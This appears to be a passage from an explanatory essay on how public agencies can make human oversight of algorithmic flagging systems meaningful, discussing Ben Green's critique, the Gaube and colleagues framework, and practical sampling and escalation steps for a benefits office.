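Making overrides harder could improve accuracy. Suppose officials in the table at the start have to write a reason for each override, and this halves their correct overrides to 20 and their mistaken ones to 30. Accuracy would rise from 85% to 86%, but the officials would catch only 15% of the system's errors instead of 31%. The rule might also deter the wrong people, since a confident official with a poor reason may write it down while a tired one with a good reason accepts the advice. The agency would also have no explanations for the accepted advice, which would now include 110 errors.

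### Can oversight make a flawed system look safe?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that policies requiring human oversight often expect officials to do things that people can't reliably do. The policies then let an agency justify a flawed system by pointing to the official who checks it, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its officials can oversee it as planned. The public could review the justification and evidence before the agency adopts the system. Under this approach, the council would need to defend its flags by showing that the caseworkers catch a reasonable share of the wrong ones, not just by mentioning the caseworkers.

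*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites Green's work and accepts much of the criticism. It agrees that oversight is sometimes impossible, and that bad oversight can leave people with responsibility but no power to prevent harm. It proposes treating oversight as a job that an agency has to design, staff and evaluate. Overseers need to have the right information and to notice and correctly interpret signs of a problem. They also need the authority, skill and practical means to act. The paper judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

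Gaube and colleagues also divide the work into layers. In the council, caseworkers would check individual flags, the data team would look for patterns and correct the model, and compliance staff would make sure everyone met their legal duties. This answers part of Green's criticism, because a caseworker would no longer be the only protection against a biased weight she can't detect from one claim.

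The framework has had only a limited test. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and it helped them find gaps in oversight. In the hiring example, they found a risk that neither of two overseers would take responsibility. But they did not measure whether the template reduced harm, and an agency could fill it in to make a flawed system look respectable, so Green's demand for evidence still applies.

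In the field studies, the Allegheny workers responded to information that the score had missed, and a tenth of the bail judges improved on their algorithm. These results don't support the strongest criticism, that officials can't oversee algorithms at all. The studies are also a reason to ask each agency for its own evidence, since little can be inferred about one office from good results in another.

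### What a manager should sample, compare and escalate

The manager could first take a random sample of overridden flags, accepted flags and claims the system didn't flag. An experienced caseworker would then check each claim without seeing the score or the original decision.

Checking a sample of overridden flags can show roughly how many of the overrides were correct. If a council has 100 overrides and a check of 50 finds that 20 were correct, the best estimate for all 100 is 40, and the true number is probably between 30 and 50. Because fewer than half are likely to be correct, the overrides are probably lowering accuracy.

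Accepted flags need checking too, because investigators report which ones were wrong but not necessarily whether the caseworker could have known. Suppose the sample suggests that 70 of the 90 wrong flags looked right on everything in the file, while the other 20 contained a visible mistake, such as somebody else's address. If the 40 errors that caseworkers caught were also visible, they caught 40 of 60 visible errors (67%), compared with 31% of all errors. The data team has to deal with the 70 errors that had no visible signs, because more careful reading would not catch them.

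Checking claims that the system did not flag can reveal errors that no caseworker had a chance to catch. Extra checks burden claimants, so the council should use its routine reviews where it can. If these reviews cover claims regardless of what the system or the caseworker decided, they can provide an independent check on those decisions, as the hospital records did in the child protection trial. If the next review of the flagged claim finds that the payments were correct, the council can then count the manager's override as correct.

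Assigning claims to caseworkers at random would also help, because the manager could then compare their decisions without worrying that one of them gets harder claims. She still shouldn't rank individuals on a handful of overrides. If 4 of a caseworker's 8 overrides were correct, the true rate could be from about 16% to 84%.

Comparisons between larger groups are more useful. If caseworkers override 12% of flags on quiet days and 4% on busy ones, and the flags are equally good, workload is affecting decisions. The manager should also compare how often caseworkers catch wrong flags for different groups of claimants, and look at what happens when the council changes a form.

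Some of these findings have to go to people who can change more than one decision. The data team needs to know about several wrong addresses in a month, and lawyers need to know if caseworkers catch fewer wrong flags for people with foreign-sounding names. If caseworkers don't have time to open the files, the head of benefits can hire more staff or raise the threshold so that the system flags fewer claims. The head of benefits should also hear about a month without any overrides, because either all the flags were right or caseworkers had stopped looking for mistakes. The council can find out which only by checking flags that caseworkers accepted.
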